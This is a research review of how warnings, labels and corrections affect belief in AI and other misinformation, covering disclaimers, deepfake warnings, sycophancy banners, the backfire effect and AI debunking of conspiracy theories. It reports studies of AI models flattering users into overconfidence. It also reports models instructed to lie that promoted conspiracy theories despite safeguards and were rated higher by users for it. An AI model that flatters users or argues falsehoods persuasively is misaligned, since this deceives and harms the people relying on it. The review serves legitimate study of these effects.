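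Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested a notice based on the one ChatGPT displayed in September 2023. They showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were correct, six contained subtle errors and six blatant ones. One group saw every answer with the line "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the other saw no warning.

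Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured decisions instead of belief. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers altered the advice so that it was often wrong. In one group, all advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information" because the assistant might not know the full context.

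The table compares people without and with the notice. The figures for advice cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from it.

| Measure | Right answers or good advice | Wrong answers or bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in answers (1 to 5) | 3.98 → 4.00 | Subtle errors: 3.29 → 3.13; blatant errors: 2.56 → 2.30 |
| Logic questions: adopted the advice | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
| Jar estimates: moved more than halfway to the advice | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% |

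The belief results are better than research on headlines would predict. The notice lowered belief in wrong answers and left belief in correct ones unchanged, so discernment improved. People probably read more carefully, and some errors were easy for a careful reader to catch. One blatant error replaced "white" with "a brilliant shade of neon green". People rated subtle errors as inaccurate only 32 percent of the time with the notice, up from 25 percent without it. The notice had no significant effect on how often people liked or shared wrong answers.

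The decision results are mixed. Bo and colleagues summarise them with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice adopted / share of bad advice adopted

A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, the reminder raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, which was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). On the jar estimates, the ratio rose only from 1.32 to 1.38, which was not significant. The improvement on the logic questions could have arisen by chance, because the researchers tested three designs on two tasks. Final answers on the logic questions were not significantly more accurate with the reminder. The researchers had asked people not to use outside sources, so nobody could follow the instruction to verify.

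Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom experiment in which reminders to double-check, included in a tutoring chatbot's replies, appeared to reduce students' reliance on wrong guidance. But these reminders were part of the reply, as in the logic experiment, whereas a standing disclaimer usually sits beside the input box.

In an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning did not change how they took its advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review this experiment and others in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the available methods. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, which tested banners about sycophancy, raises the same doubt about such warnings.

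More precise warnings may work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A user who read "This assistant often miscounts items in long lists" would know when to check, though not whether a particular answer was wrong.

Any notice that lowers trust in right answers does more harm as an assistant improves. Suppose a notice makes people reject 6 percent more of the right answers and 8 percent more of the wrong ones, as the jar estimates roughly suggest. If half of 100 answers are wrong, users reject three more right answers and four more wrong ones. If only five are wrong, they reject about six more right answers and, on average, only 0.4 more wrong ones. The logic results would support using a notice at any error rate, since people adopted more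 good advice and less bad advice.

### Seeing the same line every day

Someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day could see its disclaimer more than 3,000 times in a year. People tend to stop reacting to a warning that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong, which researchers call habituation or alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues raise this problem and expect fixed disclaimers to work best for new users and short interactions. They suggest varying the reminder or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

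It would be fairly reasonable for users to ignore a standing disclaimer. It appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help them judge whether a particular answer is right. It can, however, correct a new user's belief that the assistant never errs.

The experiments were too short to show how quickly the effect fades. Half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in under ten minutes, and half of Nahar and colleagues' in under sixteen. Neither experiment tracked whether people looked at the notice. There is no direct evidence on whether everyday users notice the line near the input box, but Kaiser and colleagues found that people ignored warnings placed beside search content, which suggests that many won't. Researchers could test the notice by showing it to some new users and hiding it from others, then comparing how often each group accepted known errors after a day, a month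 and six months.

### What the law requires assistants to display

The main disclosure laws require companies to say that something is AI, not that it may be wrong. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) describes two further duties that took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers must add machine-readable marks to AI output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that they did so. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

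California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed for social relationships. If a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, its operator must give a clear notice that it is not. Operators must repeat this notice at least every three hours to users they know are minors, and suggest a break. New York has a similar law for AI companions that requires a reminder every three hours for users of any age.

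These notices may keep people from mistaking a program for a person, but the experiments above give little reason to expect them to help users spot wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' label lowered trust in an article without pointing to any error in it, and someone who already knows they are talking to AI learns nothing new from the notice. The reminders repeated every three hours could also lose their effect as users get used to them, although no experiment here tested that schedule.

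Users can't see machine-readable marks, so the marks don't directly affect what they believe. The marks matter if platforms turn them into visible labels, which platforms have so far done inconsistently. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated content with standard marks to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, the platforms labelled 61 percent of it.

Companies may also display "can make mistakes" warnings to limit their liability, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that disclosure offers much protection. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

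## Warnings that change opinion of the assistant but not its influence

A warning can lower users' opinion of an assistant without making them less likely to follow its advice. In the clearest example, banners warning about flattery made people trust an assistant slightly less but had little measurable effect on the conclusions they drew from talking to it. Other warnings have weakened an assistant's influence, in one case by about half, so the effect depends on the warning and the situation.

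People who learn that a claim is false often keep using it in their reasoning, and this research on continued influence gives a reason to expect the gap between opinion and influence. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) describe one explanation, which is that people build a mental account of an event and a correction removes part of it without supplying a replacement. For example, if an accusation that someone was driving turns out to be fake, people no longer know who the driver was, and they may fall back on the discredited answer because they have no other.

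### Videos that viewers knew were fake

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this with deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did. In two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In a third, with 223 people in the UK, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. Some viewers first read a warning that this specific video was a deepfake. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 labelled "impossible to say".

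The second experiment had the fullest design. It added a genuine video with the same script and a general warning that deepfakes exist. As in the first experiment, a control group saw a version in which background noise hid the confession. The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29. The other groups gave these ratings:

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
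| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Genuine | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

These ratings show how much of the video's influence a warning removed:

share removed = (influence without the warning − influence with it) / influence without the warning

Without a warning, the deepfake raised guilt ratings 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, it raised them by 0.91 points, so the warning removed about 63 percent of the influence. The percentage is rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people.

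Some of the remaining influence came from people who accepted the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said the video was a deepfake, but 28 of those 52 still relied on it to judge the official guilty. In the third, 15 of the 30 warned viewers who said it was a deepfake did the same. They answered right after the video, so they can't simply have forgotten the warning.

The general warning, by contrast, removed about 58 percent of the deepfake's influence without making viewers more likely to call it fake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video, which is a tainted truth effect.

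Clark and Lewandowsky point out a weakness in the design: the official and his crime were also fictional. Some viewers may have taken the confession as part of the plot, much as a film audience accepts that a character is guilty. Spearing and colleagues followed up with two experiments of 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. The warning again reduced guilt ratings but left them well above those of people who saw no video. These experiments also used a fictional case, so they don't rule out that viewers were just following the story.

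### Banners on a sycophantic assistant

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users who are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did. In its experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

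*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning could prevent this. Each of the 2,610 participants described a real conflict from their life and discussed it with an assistant for eight turns. A banner stayed above the chat throughout, except in the control group. One version read "This chatbot is AI, not human", similar to the notices some disclosure laws require. A second said that the chatbot was AI and might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

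The plain AI notice had no significant effect on any measure. Both sycophancy warnings lowered moral trust, roughly whether the assistant seems honest and well-meaning (*d* = −0.18 for the shorter warning and −0.16 for the longer one). They also lowered trust in the assistant's performance (−0.11 for both), its perceived objectivity (−0.11 for both) and people's intention to use it again (−0.15 and −0.11). All of these effects are small by the usual convention.

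The researchers measured influence by asking participants whether they had been in the right and whether they wanted to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. A successful warning would lower the first rating and raise the second. The table gives each effect as a *d*, with its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Banner | Belief in being right | Wish to repair the conflict |
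|---|---|---|
| AI notice | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Sycophancy warning with harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the warnings failed completely. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about. They would conclude that a banner had no meaningful benefit only if the interval ruled out an improvement that large. The intervals don't rule it out for either sycophancy warning on belief in being right, or for the shorter warning on the wish to repair. The effects of the longer warning and the plain AI notice on the wish to repair are clearly too small to matter.

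The gap between opinion and influence is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The longer warning had almost the same effect on performance trust (−0.11, significant) as on belief in being right (−0.09, not significant). The evidence for a gap is better for the wish to repair, which the same warning changed by only −0.01.

Everyone in the experiment talked to the same sycophantic assistant, so the results can't show what share of its influence the warnings removed. A fall of 0.09 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right would undo 30 percent of the assistant's effect if it had raised that belief by 0.3, but only 10 percent if it had raised it by 0.9. With a group that talked to a more balanced assistant, the researchers could have measured that share.

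The assistant was also more one-sided than a typical one, because it was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary model also used sycophantic language, but that talking to it made people's choices more alike on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic reduced how much people's choices converged. Weakening an everyday assistant's influence with a warning might therefore prevent less harm and sacrifice more of the benefit.

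Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations, none of which they tested:

- Warnings may affect people's considered opinion of the assistant, while sycophancy works through feelings. The banners didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt.
- People may accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them.
- The warning may give users a false sense that they understand the system, which could make them rely on it more.

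A simpler possibility is that users can't tell when the warning applies. Standing disclaimers have the same weakness. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which even perfectly rational users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic could still become confident in false beliefs.

Participants may also have persuaded themselves. They spent eight turns explaining their side of a quarrel to a sympathetic assistant, and rehearsing an argument could make it feel stronger even if a warning had lowered their opinion of the assistant.

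Marvel and Ju (2026) studied sycophancy in political discussions in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused. If that summary is right, the failure of warning labels isn't limited to personal quarrels.

### AI labels that people believed

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder notice on written arguments. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and showed a third group no label.

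The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw a label, 92.0 percent believed it, but the AI label made almost no difference to support. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label plausibly removed at most about 18 percent of the message's influence (1.73 / 9.74). The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

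This is a weaker example of the gap than it may seem. The label called the model an expert, so it gave readers little reason to think less of the source. The researchers also asked GPT-4o for evidence-based arguments and corrected factual errors in the messages. Learning that AI wrote a sound argument is not a good reason to reject it, so readers who ignored the label may have been judging the argument on its merits.

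*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test because it used a misleading text. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, most participants read a one-sided ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining why AI text can be biased or false. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's effect on their reasoning. In the first experiment, ChatGPT's usual disclaimer did not significantly change either trust or the article's effect.

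The second experiment also tested a debunking, which corrected the article's content after people had read it. The debunking reduced the article's influence, and combining it with the passage about AI removed that influence. So lower trust in the source may help a correction work, even when lower trust does little by itself.

### Warnings that did weaken persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence that a warning can protect people without correcting any claim. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a short notice that such models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side of an issue.

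Warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 percent (confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5 percent). General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not significant. The assistant lost influence while people's opinion of AI barely changed, which is the reverse of what Ibrahim and colleagues found. In the second experiment, also telling people which position the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

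The reduction looks smaller when pooled in points. The warnings reduced attitude change by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a *d* of about 0.10, close to the non-significant −0.09 in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. Part of the apparent conflict between the two studies may therefore come from how they report their results, since a change of a few points can be half of the influence if the influence was small to begin with.

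In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a similar effect with a more pointed message. They asked ChatGPT to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, while staying truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This reduced persuasion by 28 percent. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent.

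In this case, ChatGPT was arguing for the view that most academic economists hold, so people who resisted it because of the warning were more likely to stay wrong. A warning that reduces an assistant's influence is useful only if it reduces bad influence more than good. Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't show whether their warning did this, because they measured opinions on issues with reasonable arguments on both sides.

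The transcripts suggest that the warning worked by getting people to argue back. Those who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more. In both studies, the assistant usually challenged what people already thought, so a warning gave them a reason to defend a view they wanted to keep. But a sycophantic assistant takes the user's side, so users have to argue against themselves to resist it. A warning may not be enough to make them do that.

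### Why fact-check labels seem to work better

The contrast with fact-check labels is smaller than it first appears. In Martel and Rand's pooled experiments, labels reduced belief in false headlines by only about a quarter, while the deepfake warning removed more than half of the video's influence. These figures have different baselines because the headline experiments did not subtract what people would have believed without seeing the headline. The difference still needs explaining, since fact-check labels reliably lower belief and the sycophancy banners had no clear effect on users' conclusions.

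One possible explanation is that a fact-check label identifies the claim to stop believing, whereas a sycophancy banner leaves the user to work out which replies to discount. The trickle-down experiment supports this, because correcting the content worked and discrediting the source did not. But the correction also came after the article instead of before it, so timing may have contributed. Orchinik and Rand's results also show that a warning can reduce influence without identifying any claim.

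Another possible explanation is that advice about a quarrel concerns the user's view of themselves. Most readers can easily accept that a headline is false, but accepting that the assistant flattered them may mean admitting they behaved badly. This can't be the whole explanation if sycophancy warnings also fail in political discussions, as Marvel and Ju's result suggests. A broader explanation, that people resist any warning that threatens a conclusion they like, doesn't fit Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, in which labels lowered belief in false headlines more when the headline suited the reader's politics.

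The studies also measure different outcomes. In headline experiments, participants rate the accuracy of the labelled item, which is what the label is about. Ibrahim and colleagues asked whether the user was in the right, which their banners didn't mention. An effect may shrink with each step from the warning to the final decision. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels lowered belief in the AI-generated images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, but lowered willingness to share the posts by only 0.15 and 0.11. The choice of outcome doesn't explain Gallegos and colleagues' result, though, since their AI label had no significant effect even on perceived accuracy.

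The third explanation probably accounts for much of the contrast, because it follows from how the studies were designed. The first is also likely to matter, since a user can act on a named error without guessing where the assistant went wrong. The explanation involving the self has the weakest evidence, because no study has compared the same warning on personal and impersonal questions.

### A comparison that would separate the explanations

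One experiment could test all three. Researchers would randomly assign participants to discuss either their own conflict or a stranger's with a sycophantic assistant. At the end, one group would see no warning, another would see the general sycophancy warning, and a third would see a note about one specific error, such as "The assistant said your colleague acted out of spite. Nothing in the conversation supports that." Everyone would then rate how much they trusted the assistant, how much they believed the claim about spite, and who was in the right. Two more groups, one for each kind of conflict, would talk to a balanced assistant, so that the researchers could calculate how much of the sycophantic assistant's influence each warning removed.

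- If naming a claim matters, the specific note should change people's view of who was right more than the general warning does, in both kinds of conflict.
- If the self matters, both warnings should work better for a stranger's conflict than for the participant's own.
- If the difference lies in the outcomes, the specific note should lower belief in the claim about spite but have much less effect on who people think was right.

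Repeating the experiment with an assistant that sides against the participant would show whether warnings work better when people already want to disagree.

The experiment would need about 11,200 participants, in eight groups of 1,400. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group to detect an effect of 0.15. Detecting a difference of 0.15 between two such effects takes about twice as many people per group, because each effect adds its own random error.

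## The backfire effect and correcting a user in conversation

A backfire effect occurs when correcting a user's false claim makes the user believe it more strongly. Facebook feared this effect when it dropped its "disputed" flag in 2017, but researchers have rarely found it since. Conversations with AI models have lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, though the same kind of conversation can strengthen a false belief if the model argues for it. Ordinary users can also leave an assistant that disagrees with them, which participants in an experiment seldom do.

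### The experiments that started the debate

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest mock news articles with a misleading political claim. For some students, the article also corrected the claim. In autumn 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described a report that found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq just before the US invasion. In spring 2006, a second round with another 197 students repeated the Iraq test with a simpler article and question and added other topics.

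| Claim corrected | Group inclined to believe it | Agreement in that group after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | Conservatives | Rose from 32% to 64% |
| Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue (2006) | Conservatives | Rose from 36% to 67% |
| Iraq had the weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Fell |
| Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Liberals | No significant change |

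A fifth test, on a claim from a Michael Moore film, found nothing significant. So two corrections out of five backfired, both among conservatives.

To check whether a correction's effect depended on politics, the researchers modelled each student's agreement with the claim on a five-point scale:

agreement = β₀ + β₁ × correction + β₂ × ideology + β₃ × correction × ideology + β₄ × political knowledge

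Here "correction" is 1 for students who read the correction and 0 for the rest, and ideology runs from −3 (very liberal) to 3 (very conservative). Reading the correction changes agreement by β₁ + β₃ × ideology. If β₁ were 0 and β₃ were 0.3, it would lower agreement by 0.9 points among the most liberal students and raise it by 0.9 among the most conservative. A correction backfires when it raises agreement among the people inclined to believe the claim, which means this sum is above zero for them.

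Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against unwelcome information, and that some think of so many counterarguments that they end up more convinced than before. Distrust of the media alone wouldn't explain the result, because students who distrusted the article could have ignored the correction. The article's apparent source, either the *New York Times* or Fox News, also made no significant difference in the second round.

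But the evidence was weak. Only 33 students in the 2005 experiment were conservatives. If half of them read the correction, the rise from 32 to 64 percent is about five people, with a margin of error of roughly 32 points either way. The effect also disappeared when the researchers repeated the test a few months later. They thought the war might have become less important to conservatives, or the simpler question might have left less room for argument, but they couldn't tell which.

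### Dozens of issues without a backfire

Wood and Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2016). In five experiments, they showed corrections on 52 issues to more than 10,100 people. They chose many of the issues because they were polarised enough to make a backfire likely, but none of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

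An early version of the study, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, did find one backfire, again about Iraqi weapons. Poynter (2016) reported that it disappeared when the researchers worded the correction more simply. Nyhan and Reifler later ran another experiment with Wood and Porter, in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made both his supporters' and his opponents' beliefs more accurate. The fact-check labels in Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment didn't backfire either.

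Some apparent backfires may come from the way people answer surveys. *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10, and rated them again three weeks later. After each first rating, one group learned whether the claim was true and read a short explanation, while the control group received neither.

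The researchers counted a backfire whenever someone's belief in a false claim rose by two points or more. In the first experiment, this happened in 12.65 percent of cases among people who saw corrections and 24.03 percent of cases in the control group, which saw no corrections. No single claim backfired significantly more often with a correction than without one.

Unsteady answers can produce this pattern. Suppose someone is unsure about a claim and is equally likely to answer 3, 5 or 7 each time they are asked.

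1. Without a correction, there are nine equally likely pairs of first and second answers. The second is at least two points higher in three of them (3 then 5, 3 then 7, and 5 then 7), or 33 percent.
2. If a correction lowers belief by two points, the second answer is 1, 3 or 5. It is at least two points higher in only one pair (3 then 5), or 11 percent.

So even a correction that lowered this person's belief would look like a backfire one time in nine. Anyone who studied only the corrected group could mistake those cases for a psychological reaction.

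Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that claims with unsteady answers in the control group seemed to backfire most. Unsteadiness accounted for 37 percent of the differences between claims in one experiment and 53 percent in the other. Claims that people cared about or believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the usual explanation predicts they would be. The researchers' earlier review of 31 studies found that 81 percent of reported backfires came from single-question measures, which tend to be less reliable. Nyhan and Reifler had used one question per claim.

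These results make a general backfire effect very unlikely. They don't rule it out for committed believers, since Swire-Thompson and colleagues recruited ordinary online survey-takers and did not seek out extreme conspiracy theorists.

Another version of the theory is that a correction backfires by repeating the myth, which makes it more familiar. This would be a problem for an assistant, which usually has to restate a claim to deny it. The most cited evidence is an unpublished study of a pamphlet on vaccine myths, and *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failed attempt to replicate a later finding of this kind. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' control groups, belief in the false claims rose slightly when people saw them a second time, but belief in corrected claims ended up well below its starting level. Repeating a false claim without contradicting it may therefore be riskier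 than repeating it in a correction.

### Why false beliefs last anyway

Many false beliefs survive correction, which is puzzling if corrections work. In a 2015 poll, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) gives two main reasons why such beliefs last.

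The effect of a correction fades, while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that belief had returned to its earlier level. Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

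An assistant could do much better on the second problem than on the first, because a user who states a false claim has shown that they may believe it.

Researchers still dispute how well corrections work, at least for science. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their meta-analysis of the subject against critics who argued that corrections of scientific misinformation are effective. Whether corrections make beliefs worse is a separate question.

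### Costs other than a stronger belief

A correction can change what people believe about the facts without changing their opinions. Nyhan describes studies in which people accepted the corrected facts but interpreted them to suit their politics, for instance by changing whom they blamed. If an assistant corrects a false crime figure, a user might accept that crime has fallen and still support the policy that the figure seemed to justify. This isn't a backfire, and it needn't be a failure, since people can have other reasons for their opinions.

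Public corrections may also affect what people share next. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 2,000 Twitter users who had posted one of 11 false political stories. The researchers used automated accounts that looked like real people to reply politely that the story might not be true, with a link to Snopes.

According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, the quality of the news sources retweeted by users who were corrected fell by about 1 percent over the next 24 hours. Their retweets also became slightly more partisan, and the language in them about 3 percent more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not change, perhaps because people put more thought into those. The researchers suspect that public embarrassment drew people's attention away from accuracy. The experiment measured later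 posting, so it doesn't show that anyone came to believe the original story more.

Community notes on X have a similarly mixed record. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, the study of 19,854 accounts mentioned earlier, found no overall change after a correction. However, the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts were most misleading posted 10.2 percent more afterward (confidence interval 3.6 to 17.2 percent). There was also weaker evidence that they posted more misleading content.

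An assistant's correction is less likely to have this side effect because nobody else sees it. Nobody has tested whether a private correction changes what a user later posts. A correction could still annoy the user, which also matters commercially because the user may switch to another assistant.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known test of correction by an assistant. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against that theory. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. Everyone then rated their belief again.

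Belief fell by about 20 percent, which would take someone from 80 to 64. It fell even among people with deeply held beliefs, and so did belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered. In the first of the two experiments, the only one with follow-ups after ten days and two months, the reduction was still there at two months.

In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explained that the researchers had applied their exclusion rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected data, released that September, the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20 percent. Nyhan, who had helped to start the backfire debate, told Retraction Watch that he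 and his students had reproduced the result in two separate experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The errors therefore give little reason to doubt the main finding.

The 20 percent reduction can't be compared directly with the 27.6 percent for fact-check labels, because people in the label experiments rated headlines they had just seen, while these participants rated theories they already believed. A 20 percent reduction in an existing belief is large for one short conversation, but most of the belief remains.

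AI conversations also seem able to counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging, before people become attached to them (Uko, 2026, *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*).

### Which part of the conversation does the work

A model that debunks a theory is polite, responds to what the person said, and supplies a lot of facts. Later studies have tried to separate the effects of these three behaviors.

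*Just the facts* compared eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. It seems to matter little whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised in ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the conversations worked in both cases.

The closest comparison between a label and a conversation comes from Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*. They recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Some discussed their own claim with an AI that checked it and gave counterarguments, and others saw only a plain statement that the claim was wrong. The conversation lowered confidence in the claim more than the statement did. A version that also tailored the arguments to the person's values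 did no better than one that tailored only the information.

Together, these results suggest that corrections change beliefs mainly through the evidence they contain. A large amount of evidence may be enough even without a reply to each person's own reasons. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) found that a high volume of accurate, balanced facts about elections durably raised Republicans' confidence in the 2020 and 2024 results. Conversations may therefore work better than labels partly because they contain far more information.

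Still, an assistant can address a person's reasons for a false belief, which a label that just reads "False" can't. If someone thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seems to wave, the assistant can explain that a horizontal rod held the flag out. Replacing the false explanation with a true one may also reduce the false one's continued influence.

Fear of backfire is therefore a weak reason for an assistant to avoid contradicting a user. The evidence comes from conversations with assistants as well as from platforms, so it applies to assistants better than most findings about labels do. The harder condition is that the assistant must be right, because the evidence it presents can also persuade people of false things.

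### When the model argues for the false claim

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. The researchers allowed the model to lie and told it to argue either against the theory or for it, which they called "bunking".

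Models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, and truth had no consistent advantage. People also rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the debunking model, and those who had talked to it trusted AI more afterwards. This comparison alone doesn't show whether agreement raised ratings and trust or contradiction lowered them. Either way, a developer that relied on user ratings would reward the model that promoted the conspiracy, and the same incentive encourages sycophancy.

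Debunking had some advantages. It produced more very large changes in belief than bunking did, and a later correction could undo the effect of bunking. Debunking also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while bunking had little effect on them. False beliefs picked up from a model may therefore spread less than the belief ratings suggest, although mock posts are only a rough guide to real ones.

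Instructions and training made a large difference. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. The other models complied despite their standard safeguards. An instruction to be accurate depends on the model having correct information, and accurate facts can still mislead if the model leaves out facts that support the other side.

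These experiments used models instructed to persuade. An everyday assistant has no such instruction, but a user can give it one by asking for the best case that the moon landing was fake. The user may then get a one-sided argument that they chose themselves, from a source they consider knowledgeable.

### Users who can leave

Participants in all of these studies had agreed to take part, and the researchers chose how the model would behave. Random assignment shows that the conversations changed these participants' beliefs, but not how many ordinary users would stay for three rounds with an assistant that tells them they are wrong. *Countering Misinformation* raises the same problem for training people against misinformation, which depends on volunteers and can fail to reach those who need it.

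A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the share of users who stay, *r* the fall in belief among them, and *h* the rise in belief among those who leave and find an assistant that agrees with them:

average fall in belief = *s* × *r* − (1 − *s*) × *h*

Suppose *r*, the fall in belief among corrected users who stay, is 20 percent. If 70 percent of users stay and the rest leave with their belief unchanged, belief falls by 14 percent on average. If those who leave find an assistant that raises their belief by 20 percent, the average fall is 8 percent, and it reaches zero when only half of users stay. If that assistant raises their belief by 10 percent instead, correction still lowers belief on average as long as more than a third of users stay.

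That calculation compares correcting the user with saying nothing about the claim. Correction compares more favourably with agreeing, because an assistant that agrees raises every user's belief in the claim. Correcting is then better even if few users stay, provided that those who leave end up no worse off than if the first assistant had agreed with them.

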